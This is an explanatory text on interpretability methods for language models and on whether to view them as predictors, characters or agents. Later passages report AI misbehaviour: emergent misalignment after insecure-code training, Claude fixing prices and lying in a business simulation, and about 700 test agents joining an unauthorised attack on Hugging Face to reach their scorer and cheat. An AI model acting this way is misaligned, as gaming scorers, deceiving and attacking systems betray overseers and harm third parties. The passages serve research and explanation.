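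Interventions provide some evidence that the groups of features are not arbitrary. Lindsey and colleagues chose and labeled the groups before measuring the effects of changing them, so the groups could have failed the test. If the "Texas" group had been an arbitrary set of features, replacing it with the "California" group would probably not have produced "Sacramento".

The tests are less strict than they may appear, though. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once and chose the range of layers where the change had the greatest effect. Their method of intervening guaranteed that some effects on other features in that range would match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the network's output. But even a clear change in the output shows only that the group has roughly the predicted effect. A different grouping might pass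 the same test, and the features might have other roles in other prompts.

Automation won't settle the matter either, because somebody still has to choose the rule for deciding which features are alike. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) does offer a way to group features with less human labour, which could make the groups more consistent. Pafla and colleagues also make a broader claim that interventions don't address. They argue that people come to understand a system by using it and seeing what their actions change, so a correct diagram of its insides may not help an ordinary user at all.

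### Taking the weights apart

Transcoders describe activations with a new set of parts that the original network doesn't contain. Another approach is to divide up the weights themselves. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this at Goodfire with a four-layer language model of 67 million weights. They split each table of weights W into many simple pieces, so that its effect on an activation x becomes

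Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + … + a small remainder.

Each piece detects one direction v in its input and adds one direction u to its output. A separate network is trained to estimate how important each piece is at each token, and to rate as few pieces as possible as important.

The method counts pieces as unimportant only if they can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output much. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both would have little effect, but removing just one would change the output, so both count as important. The researchers can't try every combination, so they have the computer search during training for ones that change the output a lot.

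The result had about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. Many had recognisable roles. One piece in an attention layer responded to new lines and the ends of texts. Having pieces in attention layers is an advantage over Anthropic's method, which has no features for attention. Most of the pieces that form queries and keys were spread across several attention heads, so someone who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of the computation. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the network by hand and change how it predicts emoticons.

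The decomposition still loses a lot. With only the important pieces switched on, the network predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. The guarantee about removing unimportant pieces also broke down under longer searches for a damaging combination. After 20 search steps, the output was still somewhat similar to the original, but after 160 it was completely different. Braun and colleagues point out that perfect resistance to such searches may not be desirable. They also found that the method's clear lead over transcoders disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on a range of objectives. They have shown the method only on a network far smaller than any commercial language model.

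### Training networks to be readable

Developers could instead build networks that are easier to read from the start. Gao and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each part of the network can interact with only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they removed everything that a network didn't need. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" networks that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only a task's circuit, the network did much worse on that task.

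Sometimes even a single connection can be explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports this for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse networks, far more than in dense ones.

Sparse networks are easier to read but less capable, since having few connections leaves less room for what a network could learn. *Individual Parameters* describes them as keeping only "some language modeling capability". The comparison by Gao and colleagues doesn't measure this loss, because they matched networks that were about equally good at predicting text. It doesn't show how much extra size or computing power the sparse network needed to reach that level. A company that wants the most capable product therefore has a reason to keep using dense networks.

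Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse networks to understand dense ones. They take an existing dense network and train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Training requires the combined system to keep predicting text well when it uses some layers from each network. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse network and look for its counterpart in the dense one. But the sparse network would again be a substitute for the dense one, and it could match the dense network's activations while computing them differently.

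## How can a simplified account be tested, and does passing the test make it the right one?

A simplified account can match a network's outputs and still describe the wrong computation. Suppose a network takes three numbers and returns their sum. According to account A, the network adds a and b first. According to account B, it adds b and c first:

A: s = a + b, then output = s + c
B: t = b + c, then output = a + t.

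Both accounts give 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), and they give the same total for every other input because the order of addition doesn't affect it. To find out which account describes the network, researchers have to examine or change what happens between the input and the output.

### Comparing outputs, decoding and removing parts

Comparing outputs can still rule an account out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the *circuit error* as the share of inputs on which a circuit and the full network give different answers. A high error counts against an account, but the measure can't distinguish between A and B if both have an error of zero.

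Researchers can also look for the intermediate quantity in the activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, and train a small program called a probe to calculate a + b from them. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the layer contains enough information to calculate a + b. But the network itself may never do so, because if the layer stores a and b separately, the probe can add them.

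This problem gets worse as the probe gets more complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers argued for years about how complex a probe should be without settling the question. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends following a probe with an intervention.

The crudest intervention is to remove a part, for example by setting its activations to zero. If the network then adds badly, it probably depends on that part. But the result doesn't show what the part held, since losing b + c would do as much damage as losing a + b. The damage might also come from putting the network into a state no real input produces. If the network still adds well, the part may still matter. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, point out that the information may be spread over parts the researchers left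 in place.

### Swapping activations between runs

An interchange intervention replaces some of the activations from one input, the base, with the activations from the same place on another input, the source. The new values come from a real run, so they are values the network can actually produce. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7). Researchers would test account A as follows:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activations that are supposed to hold a + b. If account A is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
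2. Run the network on the base, but put the recorded activations in place of the base's own.
3. Check whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

To test account B, they would swap the activations that are supposed to hold b + c. In the source, b + c is 5 + 7 = 12, and the base's a is 1, so the output should be 13. Without a swap, the base gives 6 and the source gives 16, so a result of 12 or 13 can't come from a swap that did nothing or one that replaced the whole input.

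If the source were (4, 5, 6) instead, account A would still give 12, but account B would now give 1 + 11 = 12 as well. The two accounts give the same answer whenever a and c change by the same amount between base and source, so researchers who used only such pairs could not distinguish the accounts by their answers.

Under account A, some swaps should leave the output unchanged. For example, the inputs (4, 5, 7) and (2, 7, 7) have the same a + b, so swapping the activations that represent this sum should still give 16. Causal scrubbing is a test based on this idea. According to Barez and colleagues, it replaces activations with ones from inputs that the account treats as equivalent and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

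Since a single swap could succeed by luck, researchers try many and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = number of swaps after which the network gives the account's answer ÷ number of swaps tried.

If 930 of 1,000 swaps gave the answer that account A requires, its IIA would be 0.93.

*Causal abstraction* is the general relation that these swaps test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the account as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. A translation links groups of activations to the account's variables. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the translation covers,

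translation of (network after the intervention) = account after the matching intervention.

In one of their examples, two neurons compare two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both neurons are zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The account replaces the two neurons with a single variable, "the inputs are equal", which the translation sets to true when h₁ = h₂. The account leaves out which input was larger because the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on it.

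In a large network, nobody knows in advance which activations to translate. Distributed alignment search trains a translation so that as many swaps as possible produce the answers the account predicts. The original version allows only linear translations, which roughly means they can rotate the space of activations but not bend it.

Even a successful swap can mislead. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which changing what looked like the right direction in the activations had the expected effect on the output, but so did changing a direction at right angles to it. A swap may also work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Its success then shows that the network can produce the output that way, but not that it did so on the original input.

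### Measuring how much a circuit explains

Researchers who claim that a small circuit produces a behaviour usually report how well the circuit works alone and what happens without it. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measure both with the probability of the expected next token:

faithfulness F = P(circuit alone) ÷ P(full network)
completeness C = P(network without the circuit) ÷ P(full network).

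To test the circuit alone, they set all neurons outside it to zero. To test the network without the circuit, they set the circuit's neurons to zero. An ideal circuit has F = 1 and C = 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

Suppose a network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, the circuit alone gives it 0.72, and the network without the circuit gives it 0.16. Then F = 0.72 ÷ 0.80 = 0.9, and C = 0.16 ÷ 0.80 = 0.2. If the circuit alone had given "Paris" 0.88, F would be 1.1. This can happen when the neurons outside the circuit mostly push the probability down.

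Korznikov and colleagues applied these measures to a five-layer language model they had designed to be readable. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. They trained the model on simple children's stories. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigned "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons had F = 0.95 and C = 0.2.

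Some of the 11 neurons responded to words such as "for" and "something", others to a named character or to hunger, and the last ones raised the scores of verbs. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. They repeated the search for circuits on 15 other prompts, and for 14 of them they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reached F = 0.95.

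The search kept adding neurons until the circuit scored well on that prompt, so the scores are less impressive than they look and don't show that the same 11 neurons would work for another hungry character. The circuit also consists only of feed-forward neurons, so it doesn't explain how attention brought the information together. The hunger test supports the label on one neuron, which neither F nor C could do.

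Another weakness of using F alone is that a circuit can score better just by being larger, since the whole network always has F = 1. Lan and colleagues therefore ask for a check that every part of a circuit is needed. They also warn that switching from probabilities to raw scores can change which parts rank as most important.

Papers define these terms differently. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how much of a behaviour an account covers, so a higher value is better. They call the equivalent of F *sufficiency* and the equivalent of 1 − C *necessity*. The "eat" circuit would score 0.95 for sufficiency and 0.8 for necessity. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

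### Accounts that stop working on new inputs

A simplified account can pass on familiar inputs and fail on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict the closing brackets in balanced sequences such as ([]){}. The training sequences used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The networks were almost perfect even on arrangements they had not seen in training, and got about 75% right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

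The researchers then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. The original still did well on new arrangements, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Someone who had studied only those four directions would have wrongly expected the original network to fail on many of the new arrangements.

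A different simplification was wrong in the opposite direction. The researchers made each position attend only to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original closely on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so an auditor who relied on it would have been too optimistic about the original.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. That may be enough for easy cases, but harder ones need details that account for little of the variation. This is a problem for any method that keeps only what varies most, because it discards those details.

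The researchers found similar gaps in four-layer networks they trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest gap came from a head that seemed to be an induction head. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying this head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so the gap does not appear with every new kind of input. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

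Labels for individual neurons can fail in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave the language model BERT a large set of sentences and looked at the ones that activated a chosen neuron most strongly. These sentences seemed to share a simple concept. With a different set of sentences, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts from different datasets as entirely unrelated.

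The neuron hadn't changed, but each dataset contained only some of the sentences that could activate it, and people found a theme in the ones they saw. Researchers can guard against this by writing down a label from one dataset and then using it to predict the neuron's activity on another.

### When several accounts pass

Suppose the network that adds three numbers stores a, b and c in separate neurons and adds them all in a single step. Researchers run it on the base input (1, 2, 3) but replace the values in the neurons for a and b with those from the source input (4, 5, 7). The network outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so account A passes. If they replace the values for b and c instead, it outputs 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, so account B passes too. Both accounts would pass every other swap of this kind, although the network never adds two of the numbers first.

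Neither account makes a false prediction about those swaps, but both are wrong if read as descriptions of the order in which the network computes. Researchers could discover this by swapping only the neuron for a, which account A doesn't mention, but they would first have to suspect there was something to find.

Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for this kind of ambiguity. They trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check passes.

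The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and several consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each at several places in the network, so the researchers could not tell from the tests which algorithm the network used or where.

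Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues say that these explanations are not identifiable. Their result is strong evidence about the tests because they checked every possibility instead of a sample. It is weaker evidence about how often the problem arises in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs that could expose a wrong algorithm, but it also has far more groups of activations where one might fit by chance.

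Conflicting accounts have also appeared in ordinary research. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) both explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of calculations that includes modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that both explanations seemed valid but their mechanisms are inconsistent. According to Lan and colleagues, a third paper later found that each explanation was partly right, and that the two could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

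### A translation that does all the work

The problem becomes extreme if researchers can use any translation they like. Sutter and colleagues proved that every algorithm for a task then passes every interchange intervention on a network, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite. All finite texts do.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
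- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so its ordinary outputs match the algorithm's.

The researchers consider these conditions reasonable and show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if the computer doesn't round its numbers.

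The addition example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Suppose the network really adds b and c first, but its activations still contain enough information to recover all three numbers. An unrestricted translation can recover a and b and add them. When the test sets a + b to 9, the translation can look up activations that make the rest of the network output 12. Account A passes because the translation performs the addition that the account attributes to the network.

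Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". Their account's one intermediate variable recorded whether the repeated name had appeared first or second. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models released in several sizes, at different stages of training.

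With complex translations, the account reached an IIA of 100% on untrained networks with random weights. These networks couldn't do the task, so they didn't even meet the theorem's fifth condition. A researcher who saw only the score would have concluded that they were tracking who gave what to whom.

The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but training may not find it. In an experiment with a much smaller network, the researchers tested an account in which the network first copies one of its inputs. The account's IIA stayed around 50% even with a complex translation, apparently because the translation wasn't powerful enough.

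### Choosing between accounts that pass

One response to the theorem is to allow only simple translations. Sutter and colleagues tested the Pythia network with 410 million weights at different points in its training. A complex translation was nearly perfect at every point, even before training began. Linear translations came close to perfect only once training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the network's ability to do the task. The test could therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one when only linear translations were allowed. Lan and colleagues recommend such comparisons with random networks as a routine check.

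But the restriction assumes that the network represents the relevant information linearly. If it doesn't, a correct account could fail the test. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a translation may be, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers can at least report how the score changes as they allow more complex translations.

Another response is to prefer simpler accounts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for a list of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is being hard to vary, which means that nobody can improve the explanation with a small patch. They measure this with

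score = log(probability of the observed data under the explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

An account is hard to vary if every small change lowers its score. Suppose an account takes 20 bits to write down and gives the observed data a probability of 1/1,024. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −10 − 20 = −30. Adding a special exception raises the probability to 1/256 but takes another 6 bits, so the score falls to −8 − 26 = −34. If the exception had taken only 1 bit, the score would have risen to −29, and the original account would have been easy to vary. In practice, it is hard to say how many bits an account of a network takes.

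This approach gives a reason to distrust Sutter and colleagues' alignments with random networks, because an account with one variable and an elaborate trained translation is not simple if the translation counts as part of the account. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that can generate it. These can rank two accounts differently. The simpler account can also be the wrong one. The school method of carrying the 1 is a simpler account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 than the overlapping paths that Anthropic's researchers traced, but their interventions supported the overlapping paths.

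An account is more convincing when it makes correct predictions about inputs that played no part in creating it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue *fruitfulness*, and Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which translations to allow. But the new inputs need to be different enough from the original ones. Sutter and colleagues calculated their scores on examples kept out of training, and the random networks still passed. Inputs of a new kind, like the new bracket arrangements that Friedman and colleagues used, are a harder test.

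Some researchers may not need a unique account. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. Two accounts that place the same algorithm in different neurons could then both suit someone who only wants to predict outputs, but they would not be equally useful to someone who plans to edit those neurons. Méloux and colleagues also discuss requiring an explanation to meet several criteria, which would rule out some accounts that pass a single test.

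Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an account of how either works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If there is no difference, the two networks probably share an algorithm.

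They first tried this on a problem with known answers. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting algorithms and counting algorithms.

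Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia networks on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The average similarity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families. This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. If the method holds up, researchers could study a small network and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the variants of these models depended on circuits that others had identified, so a mistake in a circuit could carry over into the comparison.

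### Stating what a test assumes

None of these responses removes the need for assumptions, so readers have to know which ones a claim depends on. Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers on how networks work internally, including Anthropic's papers on extracting features from language models with sparse autoencoders. None had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of them, and four didn't state any explicitly. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so with caveats.

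Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A good score shows what happened when researchers intervened, but it takes further assumptions to conclude that the proposed mechanism is the reason for it.

| Method | Result that researchers usually report | Question that the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations | The output changes as expected | Did the change pass through a pathway that is normally idle? |
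| Changing a feature from a sparse autoencoder | The behaviour changes | Would a different set of features work just as well? |
| Causal abstraction | A high IIA | Did the search create the match? |
| Decoding a concept, then removing it | The behaviour gets worse or stays the same | Is the concept also represented elsewhere? |

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. In a follow-up, two people classified 30 papers and also found no section on assumptions. But they worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text had such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted a test score for a statement of assumptions, depending on how the researchers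 resolved disagreements.

The proposed remedy is a set of reporting rules. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the method that supports it. In the main text they would list their assumptions, test each one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if that assumption were false. Lin and Liu acknowledge that these statements could become boilerplate. A stated assumption can still be wrong, but other researchers can at least see what to test. Makelov and colleagues' experiment, for example, challenged an assumption that earlier work with activation swaps had left unstated.

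Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for tracking claims after publication. Researchers could post failed replications, criticisms and partial results there, and trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be wrong, readers could see which other claims it put in doubt.

Barez and colleagues offer a broader framework for judging claims about a network's internal workings. It has five parts:

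- **Attribution faithfulness:** whether the importance scores that a method gives to parts of the network match what happens when researchers intervene on them.
- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the account covers.
- **Stability:** whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded prompt.
- **Causal validity:** whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
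- **Human interpretability:** whether people can understand the account and use it.

Specificity is a useful addition to F and C, because removing a part that everything depends on would also damage the target behaviour. Barez and colleagues calculate it as

specificity = effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on the target and control behaviours.

If removing a circuit lowered the score on the target task by 0.6 and the scores on two control tasks by 0.1 each, its specificity would be 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75.

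They ask researchers to decide in advance which behaviour they are explaining and what counts as success, and to compare their method with simple alternatives such as random directions. For instance, removing a circuit should do more damage than removing the same number of randomly chosen parts. They also ask researchers to report failures along with all five results. These steps would make it harder to publish only the examples that worked.

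Applying the full framework takes a lot of resources, especially for the studies with people. Barez and colleagues don't claim their formulas are the only correct ones. A method can do well on one task and badly on another. The thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis, so a developer and an auditor could agree on every score and still disagree about whether the account is good enough to rely on.

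## Is a language model best understood as a text predictor, a character or an agent?

Nobody has a tested account of most of what a large language model computes. People still routinely predict its behavior by picturing the whole system as something familiar, such as a program that predicts text, a performer playing a character, or an agent that acts on beliefs and goals.

### Explaining a system without opening it

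The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, you work out the state of every electrical part and apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume that the computer works as its makers intended and predict its moves from its program. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what that player would do. People who play against a chess computer usually take the intentional stance because the other two would take far too long. The intentional stance fails when a bug makes the program play a move that a rational player would have no reason to make.

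Developers didn't write the procedures that a neural network learned and can't predict much of its behavior from their own intentions, so the design stance is weaker than usual and the intentional stance is tempting.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information, using a cash register as his example. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is add prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or circuits that carry out those steps. The clock and pizza networks give the same answers by different algorithms, so they differ only below the computational level. People often forget the lower levels when they say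 that a language model "only predicts the next word".

### A text predictor that plans ahead

A language model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and online discussions. In post-training, they adjust the resulting base model to respond as an assistant by reinforcing answers they consider helpful and accurate. "Text predictor" therefore describes a base model's training better than a finished assistant's.

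Someone who pictures a language model as a text predictor would expect it to continue a text the way similar documents continue, whether or not that helps anyone. This expectation is sometimes right even after post-training. When Marks and his colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file instead of a poem.

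A system that outputs one token at a time may still compute more than one token ahead. Predicting the worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some way of multiplying, and predicting the middle of a line of verse is easier if the network already represents the rhyme that will end it.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph linked "rabbit" to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

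When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. They also suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers added the "rabbit" or "green" feature, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. To do so, it usually had to write a different line. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green". One attempt with "rabbit" produced a line ending in "timid hare", so the feature may represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

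These interventions are good evidence that Claude chose some rhymes in advance and wrote towards them. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may have improvised the rhymes in the others, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. Planning one line ahead doesn't show that a language model plans a whole conversation.

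### A performer with many characters

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a different picture in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in which a chat assistant plays a character. They suggested using ordinary words such as "belief" and "goal" for the character, while remembering that the system playing it isn't human. They compared the system to an improvising performer because it starts with a range of possible characters and narrows the range as the conversation goes on. If this picture is right, the opening of a conversation should affect the character that appears later, and different random draws should bring out different characters.

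Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed this idea into the persona selection model. In their view, a network learns to imitate many personas during pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They illustrate the difference between a network and its characters with a story written by a base model, in which David gives Linda a lukewarm job reference because he secretly wants the job himself. We can discuss David's motives without attributing them to the model.

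This picture helps explain some strange false statements by language models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. If the network builds the Assistant largely from human personas, it isn't surprising that the Assistant sometimes talks about itself as a person would.

### From bad code to bad character

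Developers can also use the character picture to predict what a language model will learn from further training. Marks and colleagues propose asking what sort of character would give a particular response to a request, because training on that response should make the Assistant more like that character.

They apply this rule to an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, and expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A programmer who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is probably malicious or careless, so the character picture predicts that these traits will show up elsewhere. Someone who pictured the training as practice in writing one kind of code would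 have expected only worse code.

In a variation on this experiment, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it explicitly, and the resulting models didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. In another experiment, training on archaic names for birds led a language model to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the 19th century.

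The character picture fits these results well, but Marks and colleagues use it to explain results that others had already published. Researchers can test it separately by looking inside the networks. If fine-tuning selects an existing character, it should strengthen features that the network already used for characters in ordinary text.

OpenAI researchers reported such features in GPT-4o in 2025. Several became more active after training that caused emergent misalignment. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it reduced the bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly describes patterns of activity that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, prompts and training data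 that bring out a trait such as sycophancy act through the same pattern.

These findings support the character picture over one in which training creates the bad behaviour from nothing. They are weaker evidence that the network represents a *person*, because a feature for morally bad text in general might also respond to villains' quotations and make answers worse. Marks and colleagues add that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their view than it is. Post-training creates some new features, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

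### When is a goal more than the observer's reading?

The third picture treats a language model as an agent that chooses actions because it expects them to achieve its goals. This is useful when the same goal can lead to many different actions. In a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Someone who pictured it as pursuing profit would have had reason to watch for both, although they look quite different as text.

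But people can see goals where there are none. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that Claude's training would have produced this goal, and think the network was playing a familiar role. Their opening words had supplied the idea that it had a secret goal, and paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI taking over the world.

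By Dennett's own standard, a system has real beliefs and goals if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. Some philosophers consider this too generous, since even a thermostat can seem to "want" a room to be warm. They would also require something inside the system that functions as a goal. An auditor can look for better evidence than a plausible story without settling this dispute.

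Suppose an auditor is choosing between two possible goals, A and B. After seeing the system act,

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(action if the goal is A) ÷ P(action if the goal is B).

If goals A and B would each lead to the action with a probability of 0.9, seeing the action doesn't change the odds of A over B, however striking it was. If the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the odds of A become nine times higher. The auditor therefore needs situations in which A and B call for different actions. The auditor can also block the usual route to the suspected goal and see whether the system finds a new one, or change what the system has reason to believe and see whether its actions change accordingly.

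Researchers with white-box access can also test a suspected goal by changing it. The planned rhyme passes this test on a small scale. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the target word, Claude usually wrote a different line that ended with the new word.

Even if a goal passes such tests, it may be unclear whether it belongs to the character or the network. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. On heads, the user would give Claude a probability puzzle, which Claude had shown it preferred, and on tails, the user would ask for help hurting a city's population. The message stopped just before the result, so the network had to continue the *user's* words. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the network consistently gave a higher probability to the outcome Claude preferred, whereas its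 base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

A pure text predictor should have no preference about a fair coin, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other speakers, or that the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first treats the network itself as an agent.

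### Inferring a motive after an incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the industry, "agent" means a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, whether or not it has goals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines why the agents took part.

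The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about the program that would score their tasks, rather than the answers. They based this on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. There was far too much to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis listed every motive that each one expressed:

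| Motive | Agents expressing it (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents expressed both of the first two motives, so the counts alone don't establish which mattered more. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was understanding or accessing the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. The scorer also seems the more likely main motive because many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. They had little reason to look for legitimate solutions, but information about the scorer could still help them cheat.

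The agents also acted on a false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out. Someone who knew only the real scoring rule would have expected them to do that. The agents' continued interest in the scorer makes much more sense if their beliefs about it guided their actions, which is a point in favour of the agent picture.

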